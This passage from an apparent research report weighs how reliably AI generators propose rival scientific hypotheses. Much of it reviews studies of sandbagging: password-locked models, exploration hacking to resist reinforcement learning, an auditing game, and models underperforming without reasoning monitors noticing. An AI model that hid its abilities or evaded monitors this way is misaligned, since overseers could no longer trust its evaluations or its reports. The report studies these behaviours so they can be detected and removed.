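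Tripling the number of attempts brought little or no improvement in the number of rules the models recovered. Recovery rose by 1.8 percentage points for Claude Opus 4 and fell by 1.4 for GPT-4o and 9.9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. By comparison, a sampler that drew every rule equally often would find about 63% of them with one attempt per rule and 95% with three. Extra attempts can't undo a discovery, so the falls must come from differences between runs. Making the models' output more random didn't reliably help either.

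Chen and colleagues explain this with a simple bound. Suppose a model has K favourite hypotheses, which together make up a share α of its answers. After N independent samples, the expected number of different hypotheses is at most

K + N(1 − α)

If five favourite hypotheses make up 99% of the generator's answers, a hundred samples will contain at most six different hypotheses on average. Someone who read all hundred could easily conclude that the list was complete.

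The stopping rule in *LLM-AutoSciLab* (2026) is open to this mistake. The system samples hypotheses in batches from a small model, groups them into families of mechanisms and stops when each family's share settles. A larger model then writes a main hypothesis and its alternatives. The shares can settle even if the small model never mentions iron, because stable shares suggest only that more samples would look much the same.

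### Asking for variety

If a model keeps proposing the same kinds of hypothesis, a researcher can ask it for other kinds. Chen and colleagues found that models tended to propose simple rules. In one comparison, none of seven models found a rule with more than three logical operators. The researchers then asked for rules of each exact complexity in turn.

| Model | All rules found, ordinary request | All rules found, request by complexity | Complex rules found, request by complexity |
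|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 38.5% | 30.8% | 3.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.2% | 28.2% | 0% |
| Grok-4 | 33.3% | 37.2% | 17.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 25.6% | 6.4% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 17.9% | 25.6% | 3.4% |
| GPT-4o | 5.1% | 14.1% | 0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.3% | 5.1% | 3.4% |

The new request helped four models and hurt three, including the two that had done best. Chen and colleagues also divided the attempts according to how many correct rules existed at each complexity, which a laboratory wouldn't know.

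A laboratory could similarly ask for rivals by family. It might request one explanation in which the compound removes something the bacteria need, one in which it damages the cell membrane, one in which the solvent kills the bacteria, and one in which the measurement is wrong. Adding these to the answers from an open request would avoid the losses in the table but require more samples. King likewise recommends designing diversity deliberately and separating the generation of hypotheses from their acceptance, which lets a laboratory generate hypotheses freely as long as it screens them strictly.

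Asking for varied hypotheses isn't enough to produce rivals, because a rival has to explain the same data. *Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation* (Sengupta, S I and colleagues, 2026) describes ExperiGen, a system that prompts its generator for plausible hypotheses unlike those already accepted, which favours new topics. Its second stage is closer to rival generation, since the generator revises a hypothesis to deal with other factors that might explain the result. For example, earlier methods led to the conclusion that the phrase "I ask unanimous consent" marks a Republican speaker in the US Congress. The strong rival is that the phrase marks a member of the majority party, and the effect reversed in sessions with a different majority.

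### Tools, longer reasoning and a second model family

A generator can find that kind of rival more easily if it can examine the data. ExperiGen pairs its generator with an agent that writes code, runs statistical tests and reports the results. When data scientists reviewed its findings, they judged fewer than 5% to be false discoveries, compared with 20–25% for earlier methods. The comparison covers the whole system, so it doesn't show how much the tools contributed. A generator of rivals could use similar tools to check whether each rival fits the data and to calculate the designer's score against it. These checks would remove many weak rivals before anyone read them.

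Longer reasoning probably helps too. On the hardest HypoSpace puzzles, all five reasoning models found more rules than the two models without a reasoning mode. These were different models, so size and training may explain some of the gap. On real data about six yeast genes, GPT-5 and Grok-4 found every hypothesis that fitted the data, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro found 86% of them, and the other three models found none. There appear to have been only seven such hypotheses, so the problem was much smaller than most open questions in biology.

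Adding a model from another company may double the cost of each search, and it's unclear whether it would contribute many new rival hypotheses, because findings on whether models share errors and propose similar hypotheses are mixed. Chen and colleagues suggest combining models when one keeps missing hypotheses, but they don't report how many more hypotheses this finds.

### Fine-tuning and hidden abilities

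A laboratory could fine-tune the generator, which means training it further on examples. The examples would be past cases in which someone found a strong rival hypothesis, and the generator would learn to produce that rival from the data available at the time. To judge whether such training brings out everything a model can do, investigators need a model whose true ability they know. One way to create such a model is to deliberately hide an ability it has.

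In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to perform well only when the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. They hid skill at programming, mathematics, multiple-choice questions and explaining faults in code, then tried to recover it without the password.

Training on good demonstrations recovered nearly all the hidden skill at programming and mathematics, often after very few examples, though multiple-choice questions needed hundreds. A large gap remained in explaining faults in code, the task most like proposing rival hypotheses. The quality of the demonstrations probably caused this gap, because training on answers from the model whose skill had been hidden closed it. Demonstrations from a weaker model also failed to recover the full skill in most cases. A laboratory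 that trains its generator on mediocre rival hypotheses may therefore get mediocre hypotheses from it, even if the model could produce better ones.

Training on one locked subject usually unlocked other locked subjects, even when each had its own password. This is encouraging for a laboratory whose examples come from a single field. But training on a subject outside the locked set was less effective, so examples from chemistry might do little to improve a generator that performs poorly in ecology.

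In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter and colleagues (2025) hid models' ability to answer multiple-choice questions about hazardous subjects and to write code. Some models showed the hidden ability only when given a password. Others were *circuit-broken*, which means that training had disrupted the internal activity behind the ability. According to the summary in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026), prompting and fine-tuning could both recover hidden ability, but only fine-tuning worked for code. Steering, which adds a fixed adjustment to a model's internal activity, failed.

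Niyigaba and colleagues later applied several methods to Mistral models built in these two ways. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. Guessing among four options would give 25%.

| Method | Password, base model | Password, chat model | Circuit-broken, base model | Circuit-broken, chat model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the start of the model's answer | 57.0 | 50.3 | 60.8 | 25.4 |
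| Five worked examples in the prompt | 57.8 | 51.4 | 26.8 | 28.1 |
| Adding random noise to the weights | 15.6 | 15.5 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Fine-tuning all the weights | 28.2 | 17.8 | 58.4 | 29.4 |
| Adjusting selected attention heads | 52.3 | 51.6 | 57.1 | 39.2 |

The last method adjusts attention heads, the components that move information between words. Some heads' activity normally rises and falls together, and the method targets the heads that lose the most of these links within their group when the model underperforms. Fine-tuning did surprisingly badly on the password-locked models, possibly because Niyigaba and colleagues concentrated on small sets of demonstrations, sometimes as few as four. Greenblatt and colleagues had needed hundreds for multiple-choice questions.

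Le and colleagues recovered much more by setting the model's internal activity at a few points to the value it has during honest answers. On Hofstätter's password-locked models, the method closed 94% of the gap between locked and unlocked performance for the base version of Mistral and 99% for the chat version, but only 44% for a Gemma model. The method failed on a circuit-broken model that Le and colleagues built.

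Their method needs a few examples of the same model answering well and badly. A laboratory has no good answers to use if its generator has never proposed iron. Even if the generator has the ability, Greenblatt and colleagues warn that naturally hidden abilities may be less prominent than ones investigators have just trained and locked. Fully recovering a hidden exam answer is therefore weak evidence that the method would bring out an unfamiliar explanation.

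### Reinforcement learning

When nobody can write good demonstrations but someone can recognise a good answer, the laboratory can use reinforcement learning, which samples answers and makes the high-scoring ones more likely. This suits rival hypotheses, because a strong one is much easier to check than to think of. Greenblatt and colleagues used it to recover most of a model's hidden skill at programming and explaining faults, as long as its visible answers were sometimes good. In mathematics, the visible answers were so poor that training had little to reinforce. A generator that never mentions iron can't earn a reward for it, so better prompts and requests for rivals by family also help prepare it for training.

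Reinforcement learning can also narrow the list. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (Sinha, Elango and Liu, 2026) shows that ordinary training favours good answers that are already common. In the paper's idealised model, the push towards an answer is its current share multiplied by its *advantage*, which is how far its reward exceeds the average. Suppose membrane damage makes up 30% of the generator's answers and iron binding 10%, and both earn a reward of 1 while everything else earns nothing. The average reward is 0.4, so both have an advantage of 0.6. But the push is 0.18 for membrane damage and 0.06 for iron binding, so training widens membrane damage's lead even though the two answers are equally good.

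The proposed remedy divides each reward by the answer's share of the current batch. With a starting reward of 1, membrane damage, at 30% of the batch, would earn 3.3, and iron, at 10%, would earn 10. In a simple grid with four equally good goals, ordinary training settled mostly on one, while the modified version reached all four. A laboratory using this method on rival hypotheses written in English would have to count different wordings of the same idea as one answer. Otherwise the generator could make "no effect" look rare by phrasing it fifty ways.

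### A reward for rivals

Training also requires a definition of a good rival. The scheme here is a proposal, and none of the systems described so far uses it. The designer first commits to an experiment. The generator then sees that experiment and proposes rivals, each of which has to meet three conditions:

1. It fits all the existing data about as well as the hypothesis does.
2. It predicts a different result in at least one experiment that the laboratory could run.
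3. It survives the experiment that the designer chose.

The first two can be yes-or-no conditions. The third can use the divergence between the hypothesis H and the rival R:

credit = fits × testable × exp(−KL(H‖R) in the chosen experiment)

Here "fits" and "testable" are each 1 or 0. The last factor is 1 if the chosen experiment can't separate the rival from the hypothesis, and approaches 0 as the experiment separates them better. The table shows the credit for four rivals if the designer chooses experiment 1, which applies the compound alone.

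| Rival | Fits | Testable | Divergence in experiment 1 (nats) | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The compound has no effect | Yes | Yes | 2.65 | 0.07 |
| The compound binds iron | Yes | Yes | 0 | 1 |
| An extra cause that nobody could ever detect | Yes | No | 0 | 0 |
| The compound blocks the enzyme unless zinc is present | Yes | Yes | 0 | 1 |

After seeing the iron explanation, the designer can switch to experiment 2, which adds iron. The generator would then earn only 0.17 for that explanation. The laboratory should therefore base the generator's credit on the designer's first choice of experiment, so that the generator doesn't lose credit because the designer responded well. The designer's own reward should depend on its revised experiment.

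The zinc rival earns full credit, although nobody has any reason to believe it, and the generator could produce another by replacing zinc with copper. Such rivals also survive experiment 2, so they would reduce the designer's score to zero even for a sensible experiment. The reward therefore needs a fourth condition, plausibility, assessed by a judge who gains nothing from either model's score. The judge might ask for a known mechanism or an earlier observation that supports the rival. But a judge who is too strict will reject the unfamiliar explanations that the generator is meant to find.

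King would reject rivals that no experiment can distinguish, which is sensible for a training reward. But a laboratory's lack of equipment to test a rival doesn't make that rival less likely to be true. The laboratory can withhold the reward for such a rival and still report it with the results.

The scheme fails if the generator shares the designer's reward. Leaving out iron raises the designer's score, so a generator trained on that score would be rewarded for keeping iron off the list. The shared reward may be hard to notice. For example, a laboratory might train both models on a reviewer's ratings of finished studies. If the reviewer prefers clear conclusions, both models would be rewarded for leaving out the rival hypothesis that would make the conclusions less clear.

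### What HypoForge and DASES reward

HypoForge rewards hypotheses that look like good science. Qian, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *HypoForge*, have a language model judge each hypothesis on seven qualities. Three are yes-or-no conditions, namely falsifiability, consistency with theory and whether data could verify the claim. The other four are empirical grounding, causal plausibility, clarity and novelty, each scored from 0 to 1. If the hypothesis meets all three conditions, its score is

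(grounding × plausibility × clarity × novelty)^(1/4)

Otherwise the score is zero. The system also compares the hypotheses with a reference set, then turns the feedback into written advice for the next round without changing the model's weights. A hypothesis can score well without threatening another one, although Qian and colleagues call the process adversarial. Suppose the judge gives a polished version of "no effect" 0.2 for novelty and 0.9 for everything else. It scores 0.62 whichever experiment the designer has chosen, but under the proposed reward it would earn 0.07 against experiment 1.

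*Let the Abyss Stare Back* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes DASES, a system that rewards candidates that survive difficult tests. One agent proposes a candidate, and another, the falsifier, builds test conditions intended to break it. The aim is to find the candidate that performs best under its worst valid test. Rules set in advance limit the falsifier to conditions consistent with the original task, which guards against contrived attacks much as a plausibility judge would.

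Li and colleagues tried DASES on loss functions, the formulas that measure a model's errors during training. It rejected candidates that a fixed set of tests would have accepted, and the surviving formula outperformed two standard ones at classifying images. The falsifier looks for a test that the candidate fails, while a rival generator looks for an explanation that passes the designer's test. The two could work together. A falsifier that tried many additives might add iron and find that the bacteria survive before anyone had proposed iron binding. Trying many tests is practical when each one only requires running a program, but much less so when each takes a week in a laboratory.

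### Measuring detection with planted rivals

The share of planted rivals that the generator proposes, in any wording, would measure its ability to find the rivals that matter more directly than its reward does, since a higher reward doesn't prove that it finds more of them. Investigators would need to use separate problems to choose the prompt and train the generator, or the result would partly reflect practice on the test.

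If the generator finds 12 of 20 planted rivals, the estimate of d is 0.6, with a 95% interval from 0.36 to 0.81. Suppose a strong rival had an even chance of existing before the search, and the generator finds none. The chance that one exists is then 0.29 if d is 0.6, but it ranges from 0.16 if d is 0.81 to 0.39 if d is 0.36. Finding 60 of 100 planted rivals would narrow the interval for d to about 0.50 to 0.70.

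Software engineers have used a similar method, *error seeding*, which Harlan Mills of IBM proposed in the early 1970s. They put known errors into a program and count how many the testers find. If testers find 12 of 20 planted errors and 30 real ones, the engineers estimate that the program had 50 real errors, of which 20 remain. The method's best-known weakness is its assumption that planted errors are as hard to find as real ones. Applying it to rival generators is still a proposal, although HypoSpace comes close by checking models against complete lists of answers.

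Planted rivals probably give too high an estimate of d because of the same weakness. Somebody has already thought of every planted rival, and many appear in papers the generator may have seen in training. A rival nobody has thought of is likely to be harder to find. Suppose the generator finds 75% of familiar kinds of rival and 15% of unfamiliar kinds. If three quarters of the planted rivals are familiar, its measured d is 0.60. If only a fifth of the rivals missing from real lists are familiar, its d for those is 0.27. After an unsuccessful search, the chance that a strong rival exists would then be 0.42, rather than the 0.29 implied by the measured d.

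Investigators can reduce the bias by using unpublished rival hypotheses, disguising the names of substances and genes, or testing the generator on simulated systems with invented mechanisms. They would still be choosing rivals that somebody had thought of, so the measured d is probably an upper limit.

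## Whether sandbagging by the generator can be detected

A generator that finds 90 of 100 planted rivals can produce strong ones, but it may leave them out when a real study depends on the answer. Its measured d would then be badly wrong for the laboratory's own hypotheses, even if it was accurate for the test.

A generator could learn to sandbag if it shares a reward with the designer, or if reviewers mark down objections to a promising result. If both are copies of the same model, training the designer to defend its hypotheses might also make the generator less likely to attack them. These are inferences from how training works, not observations of a rival generator sandbagging.

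Safety training is a less obvious cause. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) warn in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* that developers could instil sandbagging by mistake, for example by trying to remove dangerous knowledge with a method that only hides it. In microbiology or toxicology, the strongest rival hypothesis may involve a mechanism that the model has learned to avoid. If the generator offers a harmless explanation instead, without flagging the substitution, the laboratory gets a weak list of rivals because of training meant to make the model safe.

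### What researchers have seen in current models

In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) put current models in a simulated training run that tied high scores on hazardous biology questions to shutdown or retraining. With the shortest prompt, which contained little more than the fact that the model was in training, models mostly answered honestly, refused, or knowingly gave wrong answers to avoid revealing something harmful. So well-meant sandbagging does occur without anyone asking for it.

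Exploration hacking, in which a model avoids high-reward behaviour so that training can't reinforce it, was rare with that prompt. Some models began to do it when the prompt also encouraged strategic thinking and included a way to underperform. With the fullest prompt, accuracy fell by about 58 percentage points for Gemini 3.0 Pro and 45 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Those drops are better evidence that the models can underperform deliberately than that they are inclined to, since the prompt supplied most of the plan.

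In another version, twelve models received a neutral prompt and came across the same information in files while answering virology questions. A judge model classified 23.3% of runs as exploration hacking when the files contained full information and 17.9% when they contained the least. Jang and colleagues conclude that current models don't engage in exploration hacking spontaneously. That seems a little generous, because with twenty runs per model, 17.9% is about 43 of 240 runs. Still, the models did learn about their training from the files, and many that reasoned about it never acted on that reasoning.

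Developers also look for sandbagging before they release a model. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic had a model grade a random sample of 1,000 transcripts from dangerous-capability tests for signs of sandbagging or refusal, according to the system card quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*. Anthropic did much the same for Claude Mythos Preview, according to *Sandbagging*, an online reference page. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 403 transcripts from the final model and 597 from a version without the usual refusals, each on a scale from 0 to 10. By Mowshowitz's account, Anthropic accepts that a model might not always mention its sandbagging but thinks it unlikely that a model would sandbag and never mention it, though he doubts that this will remain true.

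Evidence from a newer model supports his doubt. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra controls its written reasoning better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and puts less incriminating material in it. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could underperform in evaluations undetected. OpenAI stresses that this finding comes largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra otherwise breaks safety restrictions less often than Sol. The April 2026 paper *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* cites a similar 2025 result by Li and colleagues (not the group behind DASES), in which frontier models sandbagged without being caught by monitors of their reasoning 16–36% of the time.

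Evidence that models sandbag without being asked to is weaker. The newsletter article *GPT-5.3 and Claude Opus 4.6 System Cards* says that GPT-5.3-Codex "occasionally" sandbagged, which is a reason to investigate more than a measurement of how often it happens. Such reports may also become harder to interpret. The newsletter Transformer reports that Astra mentions being evaluated much more often than Sol did, and that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator with early access, concluded that this greatly reduces the value of its tests.

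### The auditing game

If a model's written reasoning can't be trusted to reveal sandbagging, auditors need other methods. Taylor and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic tested several in a contest. A *red team* of three or four people prepared five models. Two sandbagged on at least one task. The other three were honest, but the red team had given two of them odd habits to arouse suspicion. A *blue team* of about the same size had to identify the sandbagging models without knowing how the red team had made any of the five.

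The tasks were reasoning puzzles, programming, difficult science questions, computer-security puzzles and noughts and crosses. In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts, question the models and build *probes*, simple classifiers for detecting signs of deception in a model's internal activity. In the second phase, it had another 80 hours and could also fine-tune the models on up to sixteen correct demonstrations. It could compare each model with a smaller one that it knew to be honest, but not with the other four or with the model the red team had started from.

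The table shows the probability the blue team assigned to each model being a sandbagger. A classification counted as correct if the blue team assigned at least 90% to a sandbagger or at most 50% to an honest model.

| Model | What it really did | Without training access | With training access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagged on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagged on security puzzles only | 93% | 49% |
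| Baobab | Honest, with many double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Honest, but sometimes switched languages | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest copy of the small comparison model, padded to look larger | 95% | 95% |

The blue team classified one of the five models correctly in the first phase and two in the second. Tossing a coin for each model would get two and a half right on average. The team's one success in the first phase was partly luck, because it was most suspicious of Oak on the reasoning puzzles, where Oak was honest. As Taylor and colleagues point out, the scoring rule probably encouraged the team to exaggerate its probabilities, but better calibration wouldn't have corrected its advice that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar".

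Reading transcripts did not reveal Cedar's sandbagging because its mistakes looked like those of a weaker model. Models that were not sandbagging also repeatedly drew suspicion. An AI agent that examined Baobab's answers found its 49.9% score on the science questions suspiciously close to 50%. The padding led the blue team to expect more from Yew, so they took its failures as a sign of sandbagging, even though Yew was the same model they trusted.

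Changing the prompt misled the team further. Some honest models improved more than Cedar, even with prompts that should have made no difference, such as Bible verses. The probes were the best method in the first phase. They gave Cedar high deception scores across many tasks, but they also reacted to double negatives and didn't work on Oak. The blue team never trusted them enough to rely on them.

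The team did much better in an earlier trial with simpler models, where it caught one of two sandbaggers, became moderately suspicious of the other and accused no honest model. The final result therefore reflects opponents who worked hard to avoid detection. A generator that had picked up sandbagging by accident might be easier to catch, although Taylor and colleagues do not guarantee this.

### Removing sandbagging and detecting it

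When the blue team fine-tuned Cedar on a single correct demonstration of a task, Cedar's score rose above the true level the red team had measured. After the game, the same fine-tuning raised Oak's score on the security puzzles by about 35 percentage points. The blue team missed Oak's sandbagging because it ran out of time to try this during the game.

Training removes sandbagging if the model then performs at its true level, but detecting sandbagging requires knowing why the score rose, because honest models can also improve with training. One demonstration raised Baobab's score on the science questions by 10 points, and the blue team still believed it was a sandbagger. The trusted comparison model gained 10 points on some of the reasoning puzzles. In noughts and crosses, most models reached nearly 100% because the computer opponent always played the same way and they could copy the winning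 moves. A real sandbagger's gain can also overstate how much it was hiding. Oak gained 35 points, of which it had been hiding only 13.

Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that developers concentrate on removing sandbagging for now. A laboratory that only wants better rival hypotheses might agree, but it still has reason to want detection, because deliberate sandbagging would cast doubt on every list the generator has already produced and on any other model from the same training.

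The task used for the demonstrations also mattered. Training Cedar on a science question raised its score on the security puzzles by 17 points, but Oak, which sandbagged on only one task, barely improved when the demonstrations came from other tasks. A generator that withheld rival hypotheses in one field could likewise go undetected if all the demonstrations came from another field.

The most serious limitation here is that every task had a clear correct answer. Taylor and colleagues didn't test open-ended work such as research, where they say sandbagging may be harder to detect and good demonstrations may be impossible to write. Their sandbaggers also both came from the same original model and followed a fixed habit that the red team had trained into them. Models that reason about when to underperform might resist training better, or might be easier to detect. The study had only ten models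 across both games and a single blue team, which is too few to estimate a detection rate.

### Adding noise to the weights

Tice and colleagues proposed a method in 2024 that needs no demonstrations. An auditor adds small random changes to a model's weights and tests it again at several noise levels. An honest model should get worse. A sandbagging model may improve, because the noise can disrupt whatever makes it underperform before it does much damage to the underlying ability. The *improvement ratio* expresses the result:

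improvement ratio = best accuracy at any noise level / accuracy without noise

A ratio well above 1 suggests hidden ability. Taylor and colleagues typically saw ratios of about 2 in models prompted to sandbag. But the average was only 1.094 on the tasks where Cedar and Oak sandbagged, compared with 1.038 on tasks where models were performing well. A score of 40% would rise to 43.8% at the first ratio and 41.5% at the second. The difference was statistically significant, but the ratios varied so much from task to task that an auditor couldn't have confidently classified an individual result. Picking the best of several noisy measurements also tends to raise the ratio slightly for every model.

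Jang and colleagues had more success with models that underperformed at programming whenever a certain trigger appeared in the task. Moderate noise temporarily raised accuracy on tasks with the trigger, while accuracy on tasks without it steadily fell. Comparing the two conditions made the signal easier to read, but an auditor who doesn't know the trigger can't make that comparison. In the experiments by Niyigaba and colleagues, every model scored worse than guessing after noise was added.

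Noise has a further problem as a test for hidden rivals, because it might also lead an honest generator to propose explanations other than its favourites. If iron binding first appeared in a noisy run, the laboratory would gain a strong rival but learn little about whether the generator had been hiding it. Noise is therefore more attractive as an easy way to get new rivals than as a way to detect sandbagging.

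### Countermeasures to exploration hacking

Reinforcement learning can reinforce only what a model tries, and Jang and colleagues built 14-billion-parameter models that resisted it. One passed about 65% of programming tests normally and 20% when a trigger was present, and further reinforcement learning barely changed its score with the trigger. In a version with weaker resistance, that score doubled or tripled. Another model became less accurate on biology questions when the trigger was present, while it improved elsewhere.

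These models were easy to detect, however. GPT-5-mini, reading only the final programs and short explanations, reliably distinguished the sandbagging model from smaller honest ones that scored about as badly. Detection was much harder in the auditing game, probably because the two sets of models failed differently. Jang's models planned their underperformance in writing and then produced code with deliberate faults, while Cedar made the natural mistakes of a weaker model. A generator that leaves iron binding off its list is closer to Cedar, because the list contains no faulty step for a monitor to find, only a gap that an honest, weaker generator would also have left.

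Fine-tuning on good examples worked here too. On the programming task, Jang and colleagues trained the sandbagging model on solutions from a much smaller model, keeping only the good ones, and about 100 training steps restored its full ability. Greenblatt and colleagues, by contrast, had usually failed to recover full skill with demonstrations from a weaker model, and the filtering may explain the difference. This is encouraging for a laboratory that can't get many rival hypotheses from experts. A weak model could propose hundreds, and the laboratory could train its generator on the few that fit the data and that the designer's experiment fails to rule out. The filter would have to be good, though, and rival hypotheses don't come with tests as programming problems do.

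Jang and colleagues also found that models resisted less successfully on tasks with partial credit, because the training method compares several attempts at the same problem and works only when their scores differ. The reward proposed earlier for rivals gives partial credit, but that won't help if the generator writes "no effect" every time. Each attempt would earn the same 0.07, leaving no score differences to train on. A score that stays flat through a long run is therefore a warning sign, although it may only mean that the generator can't write better rivals.

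*An Empirical Study of Methods for SFTing Opaque Reasoning* reports that two training methods restored the performance of models that a prompt had told to sandbag. The methods did this by making the models less obedient to the prompt in general, without creating a real aversion to sandbagging. A laboratory that used such a method on its generator might find that the generator also stopped following its instructions about what counts as a good rival hypothesis.

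### When there is no answer key

All of these methods compare a model's score before and after some change. The generator can't be scored on a new hypothesis, because nobody knows which strong rivals it should have found. Planted rivals make a score possible, and a laboratory could use them in three kinds of check. Each check has some support from tasks with known answers, but applying it to rival hypotheses is this report's proposal.

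The laboratory could test whether the generator's performance changes with the stakes by giving it the same planted problems in two separate sessions. One prompt might present the task as routine practice, and the other might say that a strong rival would cancel the project. Finding 60 of 100 planted rivals under the first prompt but only 40 under the second would suggest sandbagging, since the 95% interval for the difference runs from about 6 to 34 percentage points. With only 20 problems per prompt, the same percentages could easily be due to chance.

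Jang and colleagues ran a similar test when they varied what models knew about the consequences of a high score. But their strongest prompts also recommended underperforming, so the large drops can't be attributed to the stakes alone. In the auditing game, irrelevant prompts changed the scores of honest models, so the laboratory would need to try several harmless rewordings to learn how much its generator's performance normally varies. A generator that recognised the planted problems as a test might also do well in both conditions. Problems based on the laboratory's own old hypotheses would be harder to recognise, provided the strong rivals emerged only later and were never published.

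Comparison with equally able models is the least tested of the three. The auditing game allowed comparison only with a weaker model, and the blue team's wrong guess about Yew's ability shows that a comparison can be badly misleading when the expected standard is wrong. Overall scores would probably be too crude. It would be better to take the planted rivals that several other models all find and count how many the generator misses. If honest models of similar ability miss about one in ten, a generator is very unlikely to miss 15 of 40 by chance. It might still be honest, because a gap in its knowledge of metals would also produce a cluster of misses. The comparison would also fail to detect sandbagging if all the models had learned to withhold the same rivals.

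To help separate sandbagging from a gap in knowledge, a laboratory could have an expert write one strong rival to one hypothesis, fine-tune a copy of the generator on it, and retest the copy on other planted problems. One example can't teach much chemistry, so a large improvement would suggest that the generator already had the ability. It wouldn't prove sandbagging, because the example might have corrected an honest misunderstanding of what kind of answer the laboratory wanted.

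The generator might also copy its training examples, as with the copied moves in noughts and crosses. If it is trained on the iron explanation, it might start proposing that every compound binds a metal, so the retest should use problems where the strong rival is of a different kind. A poor result would also be hard to interpret, because Oak improved a great deal with a demonstration of the right task and hardly at all with demonstrations of others. Nobody knows whether proposing rivals in bacteriology and proposing them in pharmacology are the same task.

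### The cost of doubt

A laboratory that can't rule out sandbagging can at least include it in the calculation. Let s be the probability that the generator withholds every strong rival it thinks of. Its chance of reporting a strong rival that exists then falls from d to d(1 − s). Putting this in place of d in the earlier formula for a failed search gives

P(a strong rival exists, given that none was reported) = p[1 − d(1 − s)] / [1 − pd(1 − s)]

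The table uses a prior of p = 0.5 and sets d = 0.9. The last column continues the bacterial example, in which the laboratory listed only the enzyme hypothesis and "no effect", and the bacteria died in experiment 1.

| Chance that the generator withholds everything | Chance of an unseen strong rival | Belief in the enzyme hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.09 | 0.92 |
| 5% | 0.13 | 0.90 |
| 20% | 0.22 | 0.85 |
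| 50% | 0.35 | 0.78 |
| 100% | 0.50 | 0.71 |

If there is a 20% chance that the generator is withholding strong rivals, the chance that an unseen one exists rises from 9% to 22%. When the generator reports nothing, the chance that it is withholding also rises, from 20% to 31%, because a withholding generator would report nothing.

A more capable generator can't remove the doubt. Even if it thought of every strong rival, so that d was 1, a 20% chance of its withholding them would leave a 0.17 probability that a strong rival existed. The probability is the same for a fully trusted generator with a d of 0.8.

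An audit helps only modestly unless it is very accurate. Suppose a laboratory thinks there is a 20% chance that its generator is withholding strong rival hypotheses, and its audit clears 90% of honest generators but also half of those that withhold. If the generator passes, that chance falls to 12%, and the chance of an unseen strong rival falls from 22% to 17%. If the generator fails, the chance that it is withholding rises to only 56%.

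A second generator could lower the chance of an unseen strong rival more than the audit does. Suppose it finds half of all strong rivals, its misses are unrelated to those of the first, and it has no reason to withhold anything. If it also reports nothing, the chance falls from 0.22 to 0.12, and the laboratory does not have to work out why the first generator reported nothing.
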